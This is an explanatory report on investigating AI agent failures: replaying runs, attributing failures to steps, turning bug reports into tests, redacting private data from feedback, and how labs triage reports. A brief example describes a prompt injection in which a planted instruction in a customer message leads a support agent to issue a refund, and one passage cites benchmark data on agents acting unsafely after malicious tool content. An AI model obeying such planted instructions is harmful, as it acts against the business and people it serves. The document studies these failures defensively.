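How closely the lab should compare two runs depends on the user's complaint. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. The model reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one problem, the agent decided every time to quarantine a trade with a negative price, but only the first run recorded a call to escalate the problem to a human. If the user's complaint was "nobody told me", the lab needs to compare the escalation calls, because the decision was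 the same whether or not the run recorded one.

### Which step caused the failure?

Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The damage occurs when the agent issues the refund, one step after it decides to do so.

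To find the step responsible for a failure, Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue live. It repeats this many times to measure how often the run still fails, then does the same for the other steps. It reports each result with a confidence interval.

Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, which can make a harmless step look like the cause. Suppose only the second of three steps affects the outcome, and the model gets it wrong 30% of the time. Repeating the first step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, but only because the second step is repeated too. Repeating the second step also lowers the rate to 30%, while repeating the third leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore selects the latest step that has a clear effect, which here is the second.

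Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong, as in one of Shah's test models. The published figures imply that each step has a 30% chance of going wrong when rerun. If both recorded mistakes are kept, the run always fails. Rerunning one step lowers the failure rate to 30%, and rerunning both lowers it to 9%.

Keeping the first mistake raises the chance of failure by 21 percentage points if the second step is repeated (from 9% to 30%) and by 70 points if the second mistake stays (from 30% to 100%). The average, 45.5 points, is the first mistake's share of the failure, called its Shapley value. Together, the two mistakes account for the full 91-point difference between 9% and 100%. Shah's simulation gave similar estimates of 44 and 45 points.

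Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known answers and demonstrated it with simulated tools. Repeating a decision also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In Codex issue 5957, where compaction omitted the agent's edits, the model might well have written a new plan on every attempt. To test whether the omission was the cause, an engineer would have to add the edits to the summary and change nothing else. Shah's tool allows this kind of change and can also replace an action, a tool result or the model.

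Any such change needs a control, because a run that continues live may recover by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a benchmark that restores the exact state before an action, replaces the action and lets the original agent continue. The benchmark then compares the result with a paired run that keeps the original action. This comparison measures whether a proposed correction helps, without relying on another model's judgment.

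ReplayRCA and Luan and colleagues' experiments both suggest that the last step is a poor place to look for a failure's cause. In ReplayRCA, always choosing the last step did far worse than letting a model choose. Luan and colleagues repaired 20.2% of their failures by intervening once at a step that looked suspicious, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last one. The interventions at suspicious steps also included advice tailored to the problem, so the choice of step may not explain the whole difference.

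### Should a claim about a cause require an experiment?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a lab should replay a failure, at least when someone claims that the agent failed because of something in its history. A finished transcript can show that an error came before the failure, but not whether the failure would have happened without it. One earlier study they cite found that agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too.

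One analysis of a safety benchmark found no clear difference between agents' vulnerability to malicious content in responses from online services and in local files, after adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour. About 85% of the unsafe actions followed malicious content in service responses, but this doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to that source, because about 85% of the test cases that could be classified had put the malicious content there.

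Their proposed standard has three parts. The lab restores a state from the middle of the run and measures how well it matches the original. It changes only the part of the history that the explanation blames. Then it continues the same agent and compares the results with those from the unchanged history. They describe four kinds of change:

- Correct an earlier error.
- Keep the text the same but attribute it to another source, such as the user instead of the model.
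- Replace the history with harmless text of the same length, to test whether length alone is the problem.
- Insert an error, an outdated value or a compaction summary.

Changing the source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the model's rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

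Editing an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent did to its files. If an agent deleted a file and the lab edits the history to say it didn't, the history now contradicts the disk. To test the full effect of the deletion, the lab has to start the replay before the deletion or restore the file as well. *ChainSWE* (2026) tested the effect of the files and found that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

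The argument for experiments is strong, and human judgement can't reliably replace them. In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators who read the full records all chose the same step in only 74% of cases. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the full experiment they propose, and a lab can't run one for every report. Such an experiment seems most worthwhile when an explanation would lead to an expensive change, such as retraining a model. If an engineer suspects that a missing cap on order size caused the failure, adding the cap and testing it is simpler.

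### How does a written report become a test?

After finding a bug, engineers usually want a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed. Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?*, tried to write such tests by hand for 201 issues from 16 open-source agent systems. Developers had already fixed all of them. For each issue, the researchers:

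1. Set up the old version and wrote a script that triggered the reported failure.
2. Ran the script on the fixed version to check that the failure disappeared.
3. Repeated both steps three times and dropped the issue if the results varied.

Only 50 issues remained after about 500 person-hours of work, or about ten hours per usable test. The researchers attribute most of the losses to variable model output, tools and services that had changed, reports without enough detail, and systems they couldn't set up correctly. The third step also removes most intermittent failures, because a bug that appears in 30% of runs has only a 2.7% chance of appearing three times in a row.

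AgentBug-Smith automates this work for bugs in the harness. Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) write in *AGENTBUG-SMITH* that the earlier AgentIssue-Bench benchmark took 150 hours and contains 43 bugs. The original AgentIssue-Bench paper, which is the better source, reports 500 hours and 50 bugs. The smaller count may leave out bugs unrelated to the harness, but the difference in hours has no obvious explanation.

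AgentBug-Smith starts with a written issue and the code from before and after the fix. It builds a container from the project's list of requirements, and an agent corrects the setup until the container builds and a sample of existing tests can run. A language model then writes a test for the reported failure. The test may use prepared responses in place of calls to a model or the network, but it must run the real code that contained the bug. The system revises the test, and sometimes the container, until the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

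In one case, an agent crashed when it lost its connection to a separate program called Studio. AgentBug-Smith tried 25 times to write a test, but every version failed on both the old and the fixed code. In the last of these attempts, the container loaded an installed copy of the software instead of the fixed code, and the test checked the wrong behaviour. After AgentBug-Smith corrected both problems, the test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code.

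Cheng and colleagues compared AgentBug-Smith with two tools for general software on the same 225 issues:

| Language model used | AgentBug-Smith | SWE-Factory | SWE-bench-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 20.4% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 28.0% | 13.8% | 0.4% |

AgentBug-Smith reproduced 75 different bugs across the three models, and a manual check found that 74 of the tests were valid. It cost $0.56 to $2.44 per issue. The researchers chose inexpensive models, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. They have since used the system to build a collection of 200 reproduced bugs.

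Problems with the environment, such as missing libraries, accounted for 83% of the unsuccessful attempts. Some of these were the researchers' own problems, including full disks and lost logs, but a record of the user's software would probably still save a lab a lot of work.

AgentBug-Smith has access to the developer's fix when it writes a test. A new report would be harder to turn into a test because the lab doesn't have a fix yet, so the user has to supply the expected result. The lab also has to decide what the simulated model should return. If the report includes the raw output that triggered the bug, the lab can use that. Otherwise, an engineer has to guess and may write a test for a different bug.

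### Shortening a run that fails only sometimes

A failure may recur reliably enough to study but still take hundreds of steps to reach. The lab can replay the early steps and run the agent live only from a later starting point, looking for the latest one from which the failure still recurs at about the same rate. Each new trial then takes less time and needs fewer model calls.

The lab can also remove files, messages or tools, as in delta debugging. Removing an early message changes every later request that would have included it, so a strict replay would stop. The engineer has to give the model the edited context and continue live from there.

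The lab also needs a rule for deciding whether the original failure is still present after each removal. Suppose that failure recurs in 60% of runs, and a similar failure with a different cause appears in 10%. The lab runs ten trials each time and treats the original failure as still present if at least four trials fail. If the removed part was irrelevant, there is a 5.5% chance that fewer than four trials fail and the lab wrongly puts the part back. If the removed part was the cause, there is a 1.3% chance that four or more trials fail anyway and the lab wrongly discards it.

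If each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, a reduction that takes 19 tests has a 62% chance of including at least one wrong decision. The lab should therefore run the final, shortened version many more times and compare its failure rate with the original's.

A removal may also make the failure less common without preventing it. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, there is about a 35% chance that a lab using the four-in-ten rule will conclude that the failure is still present. Recording the failure rate and its confidence interval is better than recording only "yes" or "no".

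Labs should also use the same number of trials for every version they compare. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Its answers will all agree in 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests, so the agent would look less consistent just because the lab had tested it more.

### Can replay explain why the model made the mistake?

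The main objection to replay is that it shows what the harness did with the model's output but not why the model produced it. In the trading incident, a full replay copies the order for 1,000 shares from the record, so it would look the same whether the cause was an ambiguous request, a confusing tool description or bad luck.

This is true of full replay, but a lab can fix the order tool without knowing why the model misread the amount. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether the record of a failure supports changing the harness, the model or both. In the trading case, the record clearly supports the cap, but it can't show whether retraining would help.

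The lab can also test possible causes by changing the model's context and letting it respond again. Suppose the order tool has a field called "amount", and an engineer renames it "number of shares". If the model misreads 20 of 100 requests with the old name and 2 of 100 with the new one, the name is a confirmed cause, and the lab can fix it. The experiment doesn't show what happened inside the model or which part of its training made the old name confusing.

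## What can a user send without exposing private data?

The safest useful report contains a small, invented version of the task that still makes the agent fail, along with the version numbers, settings and IDs the lab needs. Inventing such a task takes work, and some failures disappear when the task is changed. The raw session is better evidence, but it may contain other people's data as well as the user's own.

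### What may a transcript contain?

Suppose an employee at a small company asks a coding agent to count the company's 212 customers by country. The agent reads a customer file, a settings file and an email thread about how the customer file is laid out. It then writes a short script and produces a neat table, but the numbers in the table add up to only 209. The employee wants to report this silent error. The session now contains:

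- customer records, with names, email addresses and countries
- a database password from the settings file
- a colleague's messages, one of which mentions being off sick
- source code, including company programs that the agent read before writing its script
- file paths, which may include the employee's full name or the name of a client.

The employee typed one sentence, and the agent fetched everything else. The screen may have collapsed most of what the agent fetched, so rereading the visible conversation is a poor way to check for private data. Searching the raw session file for terms such as "@", "password" and the names of clients is better.

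### Whose permission does the user need?

The lab's servers already processed the data during the run, but sending a report can change how long the lab keeps the data, what it uses the data for and who reads it. For business customers, Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code data for 30 days, but it keeps transcripts sent through the `/feedback` command for five years. The change is smaller for people on personal plans who let Anthropic train models on their sessions, because Anthropic normally keeps their data for five years anyway.

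The employee can agree to share their own data, but not the customers' or the colleague's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its exemption for purely personal or household activities doesn't apply to counting a company's customers. Under Article 6, an organisation needs a legal basis for using such data. One basis is consent from the person the data is about. The company may have another, such as a legitimate interest in getting its software fixed, but an employee clicking "yes" doesn't establish that it does.

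Article 5 also requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. If four invented customer records are enough to show the failure, it is hard to justify sending 212 real ones. Information about the colleague's illness needs more care, because Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data.

Employment contracts often require employees to keep company information confidential, and the company may owe the same duty to its customers and suppliers. In the US and the EU, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employee who posts company code in a public bug tracker could therefore weaken the company's trade secret protection as well as break a contract.

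Labs may leave it to the sender to check what can be shared. OpenAI tells organisations that by sharing data with it, they confirm they have the appropriate permissions. It also asks them to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information.

Permission to give an agent private data may not extend to including that data in a failure report. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement for organisations that handle US health records. It allows patient information in messages to the model, but Anthropic doesn't expect that information in support tickets. A hospital could therefore send a patient's record to the model but shouldn't paste it into a ticket about the model's answer.

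### What do current feedback tools send?

The table compares five ways to send feedback. It draws on Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's description of its feedback command in *Codex Telemetry*, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

| Route | What the company receives | How long it keeps this | May it train models on this? |
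|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/feedback` | The full conversation, including code | 5 years | Apparently yes |
| Claude Code transcript survey | The main and subagent transcripts and the raw session log, minus known key patterns | Up to 6 months | No |
| Thumbs ratings in Claude | The whole conversation, minus raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Codex `/feedback` | A category and optional note, plus recent logs if the user agrees | Codex's settings guide gives no period | The settings guide doesn't cover this |
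| Gemini Apps feedback | The conversation, uploaded files and personal content from connected apps | Depends on Google's Privacy Policy | Depends on Google's Privacy Policy |

Anthropic's terms for feedback have changed. Anthropic once promised not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code. By May 2026 the documentation had dropped that promise and stated only that Anthropic may use feedback to improve its products and services. A separate page for business customers, *Is my data used for model training?*, states more directly that Anthropic may train on a customer's chats and coding sessions if the customer reports feedback or a bug.

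The transcript survey gives the lab a lot of evidence under fairly protective privacy terms, but users can't open it when they need it. Claude Code sometimes asks for a rating, which sends no transcript, and may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session. The only answers are "yes", "no" and "don't ask again", so the employee couldn't explain that three customers were missing. An engineer might read the whole session and see nothing wrong with the table.

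For the survey, Claude Code removes only text that matches known patterns of API keys and access tokens, and sends source code and file contents unchanged. It could easily miss the database password, because a made-up password doesn't follow a known pattern. Anthropic describes this filter only for the survey, so people using `/feedback` shouldn't rely on it. Anyone who finds a working password in a session they have already sent should change the password.

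Another risk of `/feedback` is that it can also open an issue in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. This step is optional, and users should check what the issue contains before agreeing.

When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user, but it could hide the cause of a failure that began in an earlier chat. Deleting the chat probably doesn't delete the copy kept as feedback. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic erases a deleted chat within 30 days but keeps feedback data for five years.

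Codex sends nothing until the user runs `/feedback` and confirms. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* explains that the user can then choose whether to include logs or diagnostics. The logs cover only the most recent part of the session, up to about 4 MiB, so a report on a long session may lack the step where the trouble started. Sending the report soon after the failure makes this less likely.

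Sometimes leaving out the logs is the only way to get a report through. In the forum thread *The "Provide Feedback" form is broken*, users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describe a form that hung on "Submitting" until they turned off the option to attach server logs. One noted that leaving out the logs could handicap Google's developers. A user in this position should at least include the time of the failure and any error message in the text of the report.

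A tool may also upload far more than a report requires. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes an engineer who looked into Grok's command-line tool and concluded that it seemed to collect entire code repositories, including sensitive information. The source code of Codex's harness is public, so anyone can check what it uploads.

### What is lost when a report leaves out a tool's result?

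The data sent with a thumbs rating in Claude excludes raw content from connectors (which link Claude to services such as Google Drive) and other outside tool servers. This protects the people whose documents Claude read, but if one of those documents caused the failure, the report will lack the most important evidence.

Suppose a user asks Claude for a project's budget. Claude finds a document in Google Drive and answers €40,000, when the correct figure is €46,000. After a thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the question and the wrong answer but not the document, and several explanations remain possible:

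- The connector returned an old version of the document.
- It returned only the first part of the document, and the final figure came later.
- The document listed a draft budget and an approved one, and Claude chose the draft.

The first two point to the connector and the third to the model, and an engineer can't tell them apart from the conversation alone.

The user can supply the missing evidence by copying the relevant lines into the conversation before rating the answer, because Anthropic may include text the user copied in. The figures can be made up. For example, an engineer could build a simulated tool result and test it using the lines "Draft budget: €10,000. Approved budget: €12,000" and a note that Claude gave the draft figure. The user should also mention how long the document was and where the two lines appeared, since either could matter.

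An engineer shouldn't simply rerun the conversation with the copied lines in it, because those lines are now in the user's message, and a model may treat the same words differently when they come from a tool.

Leaving out raw content doesn't guarantee privacy, because Claude's answer may repeat what it read. If the answer names an employee and gives their salary, Anthropic receives both.

Unlike feedback to Anthropic, feedback on Google's Gemini Apps includes personal content that Gemini got from connected apps. That should make tool failures easier to diagnose, but it sends more data about other people. Google's approach seems better than Anthropic's when all the documents belong to the user, but worse when they belong to someone else.

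### What if the employer or the product blocks reports?

Some organisations have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the lab doesn't store prompts or answers once the model has responded. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* lists exceptions for legal requirements and misuse, and if a session is flagged for a policy violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. In these organisations, Claude Code never prompts users to share a transcript, and trying to send a report that Claude has drafted produces an error saying that feedback collection isn't available. Claude Code submits these drafts the same way as `/feedback` reports, so `/feedback` is presumably blocked too.

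The lab then has no stored prompts, and a request ID may not help it find the conversation. The raw session on the user's computer may be the only record, so the user should copy it before it expires. Repeating the task from a personal account is a bad workaround, because the agreement doesn't cover it and Anthropic would handle the company's code under its ordinary consumer terms.

Sending an invented version of the task is more promising. Under one type of zero-retention agreement, Anthropic lets API customers turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, because some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require it. The other workspaces keep zero retention. A customer could reproduce the failure in that workspace with invented files, then give Anthropic the request IDs. Anthropic would have a record to examine that contained none of the real files.

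Claude Code turns off `/feedback`, error reports and telemetry by default for people who use Claude through a cloud provider. The rating survey stays on, so it may be the only built-in way for them to reach Anthropic.

Where a user should send a report also depends on which company processes the prompts and answers. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon does, so a user should start by giving Amazon the request ID. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does, although `/feedback` is still off by default. "I use Claude on AWS" could mean either service, so a report should give the exact name.

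Administrators can also turn off Claude's thumbs ratings for a whole organisation, or `/feedback` in Claude Code and Codex. An employee who finds a feedback tool disabled should ask the administrator before looking for another way to send the data.

The administrator may also have evidence that the employee has lost. Organisations can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve records of their members' activity, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' own computers. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default, but for only 30 days if the organisation has the health-data arrangement. The API doesn't capture local sessions under zero data retention.

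### Reports the agent drafts itself

Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code has let Claude draft feedback for the user with a tool called SendFeedback. Anthropic says Claude may write a draft when a tool keeps failing, when it can't help with a request, when it or the user notices a mistake, or when the user asks for one. Claude Code saves the draft on the user's computer, in `~/.claude/feedback/drafts/`, and Anthropic receives nothing until the user sends it.

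The user first sees a card with the draft's title. Pressing 2 twice sends the draft as written, without the transcript. The user can also open the draft, edit it, and choose whether to attach the transcript. This setting defaults to "yes" if the transcript is still available, so anyone who opens a draft to check for private data should check the setting too.

The report includes the Claude Code version, the operating system, the model and the IDs of recent API requests. Users often forget these details, which reveal little about anyone else.

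Sending from the card is quick and fairly private, but the lab receives an explanation with little evidence. In the customer example, Claude might wrongly write that the file contained three invalid records. The request IDs could help an engineer find the lab's record of the session, if it still exists.

The draft can also contain private data, since a careful description of the failure might quote a customer's name or an error message with a file path. Claude Code doesn't send the working directory it stores with a draft, but the same path may well appear in the transcript. Users should read a draft before sending it, even if they leave out the transcript.

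The main advantage of these drafts is probably that Claude can write one while the failed tool calls are still in its context, whereas a user might write from memory the next day. But the queue holds only ten drafts across all sessions, and Claude Code deletes the oldest when Claude adds an eleventh. A draft also expires after 30 days, or sooner if the user has set a shorter period for keeping sessions.

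Claude Code offers these drafts only in interactive terminal sessions that run on the user's own machine and use the Claude API directly. It doesn't offer them to organisations with zero data retention or the health-data arrangement, so the people with the most sensitive data have to write their own reports.

### How can a user hide data without hiding the failure?

Redaction means removing or replacing private material in a report. The user should redact a copy and keep the original, because the lab may ask about something the redacted version no longer shows. Keeping the original matters even more if the agent has caused serious harm.

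Consistent placeholders are better than a single redaction label. If the employee replaces every email address with "[REDACTED]", 212 customers appear to share one address, and a script that matches customers by email will fail in a new way. The script can still match records across files if each address is always replaced with its own placeholder, such as `person017@example.com`.

The placeholder also needs to keep whatever the failure may depend on:

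- Unusual characters can be the trigger. Codex crashed on an environment variable called RÖDBURK, and a user who had renamed it VARIABLE_1 would have hidden the bug.
- Format matters if a program checks it. A date should become another valid date, and a phone number another phone number.
- Length matters if the failure depends on a long context. Replacing a 3,000-line file with "[file removed]" may prevent the compaction that caused the trouble, so filler of about the same length is safer.
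- A model may react to the placeholders themselves. An agent that sees "[REDACTED]" in every row might stop and ask for the real data.

If the company keeps a list that links the placeholders to real names, the GDPR still treats the data as personal, at least for anyone who can get hold of that list.

The encrypted items in a raw session, which hold compacted history and reasoning, are harder to redact. Even if the user replaces a customer's name everywhere it is visible, the name may still reach the provider inside one of these items. To be safe, the user should remove them from the copy and tell the lab they are missing. Engineers can still read the edited session, but they may not be able to continue it from the same point.

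### Testing whether the failure survives redaction

The missing customers in the example were all in Namibia, whose two-letter country code is NA. The agent's script used pandas, a Python library for working with tables. By default, pandas reads the text "NA" as a missing value, and its grouping function leaves out rows where the grouping value is missing. The script therefore dropped all three customers without raising an error.

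The employee doesn't know yet that the country code NA causes the miscount. To protect the customers, they replace each name, email address and country with a placeholder, so NA becomes COUNTRY_07. When the lab runs the agent on this file, the agent counts all 212 customers correctly. The engineer may well close the report as non-reproducible, even though every step in it was accurate.

The employee can catch the problem before sending anything:

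1. Run the agent's saved script on the original file. It counts 209 customers.
2. Run the same script on the redacted file. It counts 212, so the redaction has removed the trigger.
3. Put back one column at a time. With the real country codes and everything else still replaced, the script counts 209 again, so the trigger is in the country column.
4. Make a new file with four invented customers and the codes DE, KE, NA and PT. The script counts three.
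5. Start the agent afresh on the new file several times, because it may write a different script each time.

The first four steps don't call the model, so the script should give the same answer every time and one run of each is enough. They also help the lab narrow down the cause, since changing only the country column makes the failure appear or disappear.

The fifth step requires comparing how often the agent fails on the new file and on the original, as when testing a fix. Ten clean runs on the new file are strong evidence that the trigger is gone if the agent failed in 8 of 10 runs on the original, but weak evidence if it failed only once.

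A very small file can also make the failure rarer, because an agent is more likely to notice one customer missing from four than three missing from 212. If the failure does become rarer, the employee can use a script to generate 212 invented customers, including three in Namibia.

### Hashes, invented projects and local tests

A hash is a safe way to identify a file that the lab already has, such as a public software library, but it doesn't protect short values. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash all of them to find the match. The user should send a placeholder instead of a value like this.

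If a failure depends on a project's code, the user can build a small synthetic repository, an invented project with the same relevant features. Fitch's one-line test for the Codex library-path bug is close to ideal because it contains no company code. For other failures, the synthetic repository must copy more of the original's structure. If Claude Code runs out of memory in one large codebase, the synthetic version may need a similar number of files of similar sizes, filled with meaningless text.

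A user who can't send even a reduced version can still test possible causes on their own machine and send only the results. An engineer might ask them to turn off one feature flag, or to replay the session with recorded model outputs and say which request differs first. This can be slow because each new question requires another exchange of messages. A live re-run with the original files also sends the private data to the model provider again, whereas a full replay can keep it on the user's machine.

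### Generating a harmless input automatically

*Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a system that automates the search for a harmless input. The system follows a program as it processes the private input and records the condition at each branch, such as "the third character is an apostrophe". It then looks for a new input that meets the same conditions but is otherwise unrelated to the original. The program follows the same path to the same error with the new input, so the user can send that instead.

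The system also measures how much private information the new input reveals. Suppose a program reads eight characters, each with 256 possible values, for a total of 64 bits of information. If the only condition is that the third character is an apostrophe, one value in 256 qualifies, so the report reveals log₂(256) = 8 bits and the other 56 stay private. If the condition is only that the third character is one of the 52 upper- or lower-case letters, the report reveals log₂(256/52), or about 2.3 bits. In tests on real errors in real programs, the system revealed almost no private information.

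This approach is well suited to the ordinary code around a model, such as a harness that crashes on a particular tool argument, but much less so to the model itself. A language model does roughly the same arithmetic whatever the text contains, so two inputs can follow the same path through its code and produce completely different answers. No short list of conditions describes which texts would cause the same mistake.

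Even with ordinary code, the new input can lose the meaning that made the result wrong. Pandas also treats "N/A" as a missing value, so a system like this might replace Namibia's code with "N/A". The script would still drop the row, but an engineer could reasonably think this was correct, because "N/A" usually means the country is unknown. The employee would have to add that the original value was a valid country code and that they expected the script to count all 212 customers.

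## How do labs sort and investigate users' reports?

Even a complete report with the private data removed may never reach an engineer. Claude Code's public issue tracker alone receives nearly 300 new issues a day, so software does most of the sorting. Whether a report reaches an engineer depends partly on how easily the lab can connect it with internal records and other people's reports.

### The path from report to fix

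Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of past investigations suggest a path with six steps:

1. The report arrives through a feedback command, a support request or a public tracker. People or software label it by kind and severity, which is called triage.
2. Software compares it with earlier reports and removes duplicates.
3. If the report has a session or feedback ID, the lab looks up the matching telemetry, the technical data the product sent automatically.
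4. Engineers form a hypothesis, often by looking for a recent change that could explain several reports.
5. They try to reproduce the failure and test the hypothesis.
6. They ship a fix or undo the change, then watch whether the complaints stop.

Engineers don't always follow this order. In October 2025, OpenAI found a bug by reading its own code, then matched it to complaints users had already sent.

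### How many reports are there?

*Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale*, by the GitHub user azkore (2026), gives the most detailed public count of Claude Code issues. Claude did the research and writing, but the analysis explains its method and the totals add up. By 14 March 2026, users had filed 32,769 issues in about 13 months, and 5,978 were still open. About 2,003 new issues arrived each week.

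No lab could reproduce every reported failure by hand. Rahardja and colleagues spent about 500 hours trying to turn 201 issues into tests, or roughly two and a half hours each. At that pace, Claude Code's new issues would require about 125 full-time engineers.

Bots do much of the work instead. One Claude model checks every new issue for duplicates and another labels it. Other bots then close issues according to their labels:

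| Label | Closed issues | When a bot closes the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 10,069 | 3 days after the duplicate notice |
| Autoclose | 5,502 | After 14 days |
| Stale | 3,147 | After 28 days without activity |
| Invalid | 918 | After 3 days |
| Needs information | 15 | After 7 days |
| Needs reproduction | 11 | After 7 days |

azkore estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of all closures. The lower figure counts only duplicates and stale issues, and the upper one adds the autoclose and invalid labels. Some users close their own issues after seeing a label, so the exact share is uncertain.

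Only 26 issues were closed under the two labels for missing evidence, although some incomplete reports were probably closed as stale instead. Making a report thorough therefore does little to keep it open if a bot flags it as similar to an earlier one.

Automated duplicate handling can repeatedly close reports of a bug that nobody has fixed. A bot matches a new issue to an older one, posts a duplicate notice, and closes the new issue three days later unless its author gives the notice a thumbs-down. Another bot locks the closed issue after a week. If the bug persists, the user can't comment there and has to file a new issue, which the first bot may match to the locked one.

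In one example, names that users gave sessions with `/rename` later vanished from the list of sessions to resume. Users worked out that Claude Code wrote the name into the session file but, when building the list, searched for it only near the end of the file, so a few more exchanges pushed it out of range. One user, azkore, found at least 12 issues about this group of bugs over two months, with no visible reply from Anthropic's staff on any of them. On a broader issue, an Anthropic engineer promised to raise the problems with the team. The engineers may have worked on the bug without saying so in public, but users had no way to tell.

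Someone who gets a duplicate notice should read the linked issue within the three days. If the failure is different, a thumbs-down keeps the new report open, and a comment explaining the difference may help whoever reads it. If it is the same, the user can add their version and evidence to the older issue while it is unlocked. Ten or more thumbs-up also protect an issue from the stale and autoclose bots.

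Other agents have backlogs too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts issues from March 2025 to February 2026 in five open-source agent harnesses and two older developer tools. The table shows three of the harnesses and both older tools.

| Project | New issues per day | Share closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 44.4 | 81.8% | 1,808 |
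| OpenCode | 31.0 | 54.0% | 3,965 |
| Codex | 19.0 | 77.8% | 1,238 |
| VS Code (older tool) | 109.8 | 89.3% | 4,278 |
| GitHub CLI (older tool) | 3.1 | 82.1% | 200 |

The paper's figures show that VS Code received more than twice as many issues a day as Gemini CLI, so they don't support its claim that the agents' issue rates are far above those of even heavily used traditional projects such as VS Code. The share of issues closed is also a poor measure of bugs fixed. In December 2025, for example, VS Code's maintainers and bots closed 5,951 issues in an end-of-year clear-out.

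Resolution times can also be misleading. The median was 0.82 days for OpenCode, 6.21 for Qwen Code and 10.84 for Gemini CLI, but OpenCode had the largest backlog of the five agents. The median presumably covers only resolved issues, so a project that resolves easy reports quickly and leaves the hard ones open will look fast.

### Which update made it worse?

A lab trying to trace a complaint to a change has many changes to consider. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week during the study, compared with 0.8 for VS Code. A complaint that "it got worse this week" could refer to any of a dozen versions, and many agents update automatically.

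Users tend to blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by keeping the model fixed and running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Some of that range is probably chance. Two runs of the same task by the same release gave different results 12.3% of the time, and a rough calculation from that rate suggests that even 35 identical releases would have shown a spread of about ten percentage points.

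Token use changed more clearly. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest used nearly 668,000. Some increases were sudden. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. The researchers traced the increase to two code changes, one to the search tools and one to how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes had passed the project's automated tests.

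A user would have noticed a slower agent and a shrinking usage allowance, and might reasonably have suspected a new model. An engineer would have learned much more from the version numbers before and after the change than from that suspicion.

### Three server faults that looked like one

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late that month, when they became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in its servers and software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the details:

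| Fault | What it did | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Sent requests to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4 users, with very few on Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| Output corruption, from 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 users, but not on other companies' clouds |
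| Compiler bug, from 25 August | Sometimes excluded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5 users, and probably some using Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, and two days later it reached the 16% peak mentioned earlier. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one person could get repeated bad responses while a colleague making the same request noticed nothing.

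Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no good way to connect online reports with recent changes to its servers, and nobody immediately suspected the change made that day. Its evaluations didn't show the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that checks only the final result can miss a fault that causes mistakes in earlier steps.

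The privacy controls described earlier also slowed the search, because engineers couldn't simply browse for bad answers. Anthropic could learn from a public complaint that someone was unhappy, but submitted feedback could also include a conversation for engineers to examine.

A report that "Claude got worse in August" fits all three faults, while "Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API, 27 August, Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence" points clearly to the output corruption. A user could have written the second report without knowing anything about Anthropic's servers.

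The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. Its effects changed with the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

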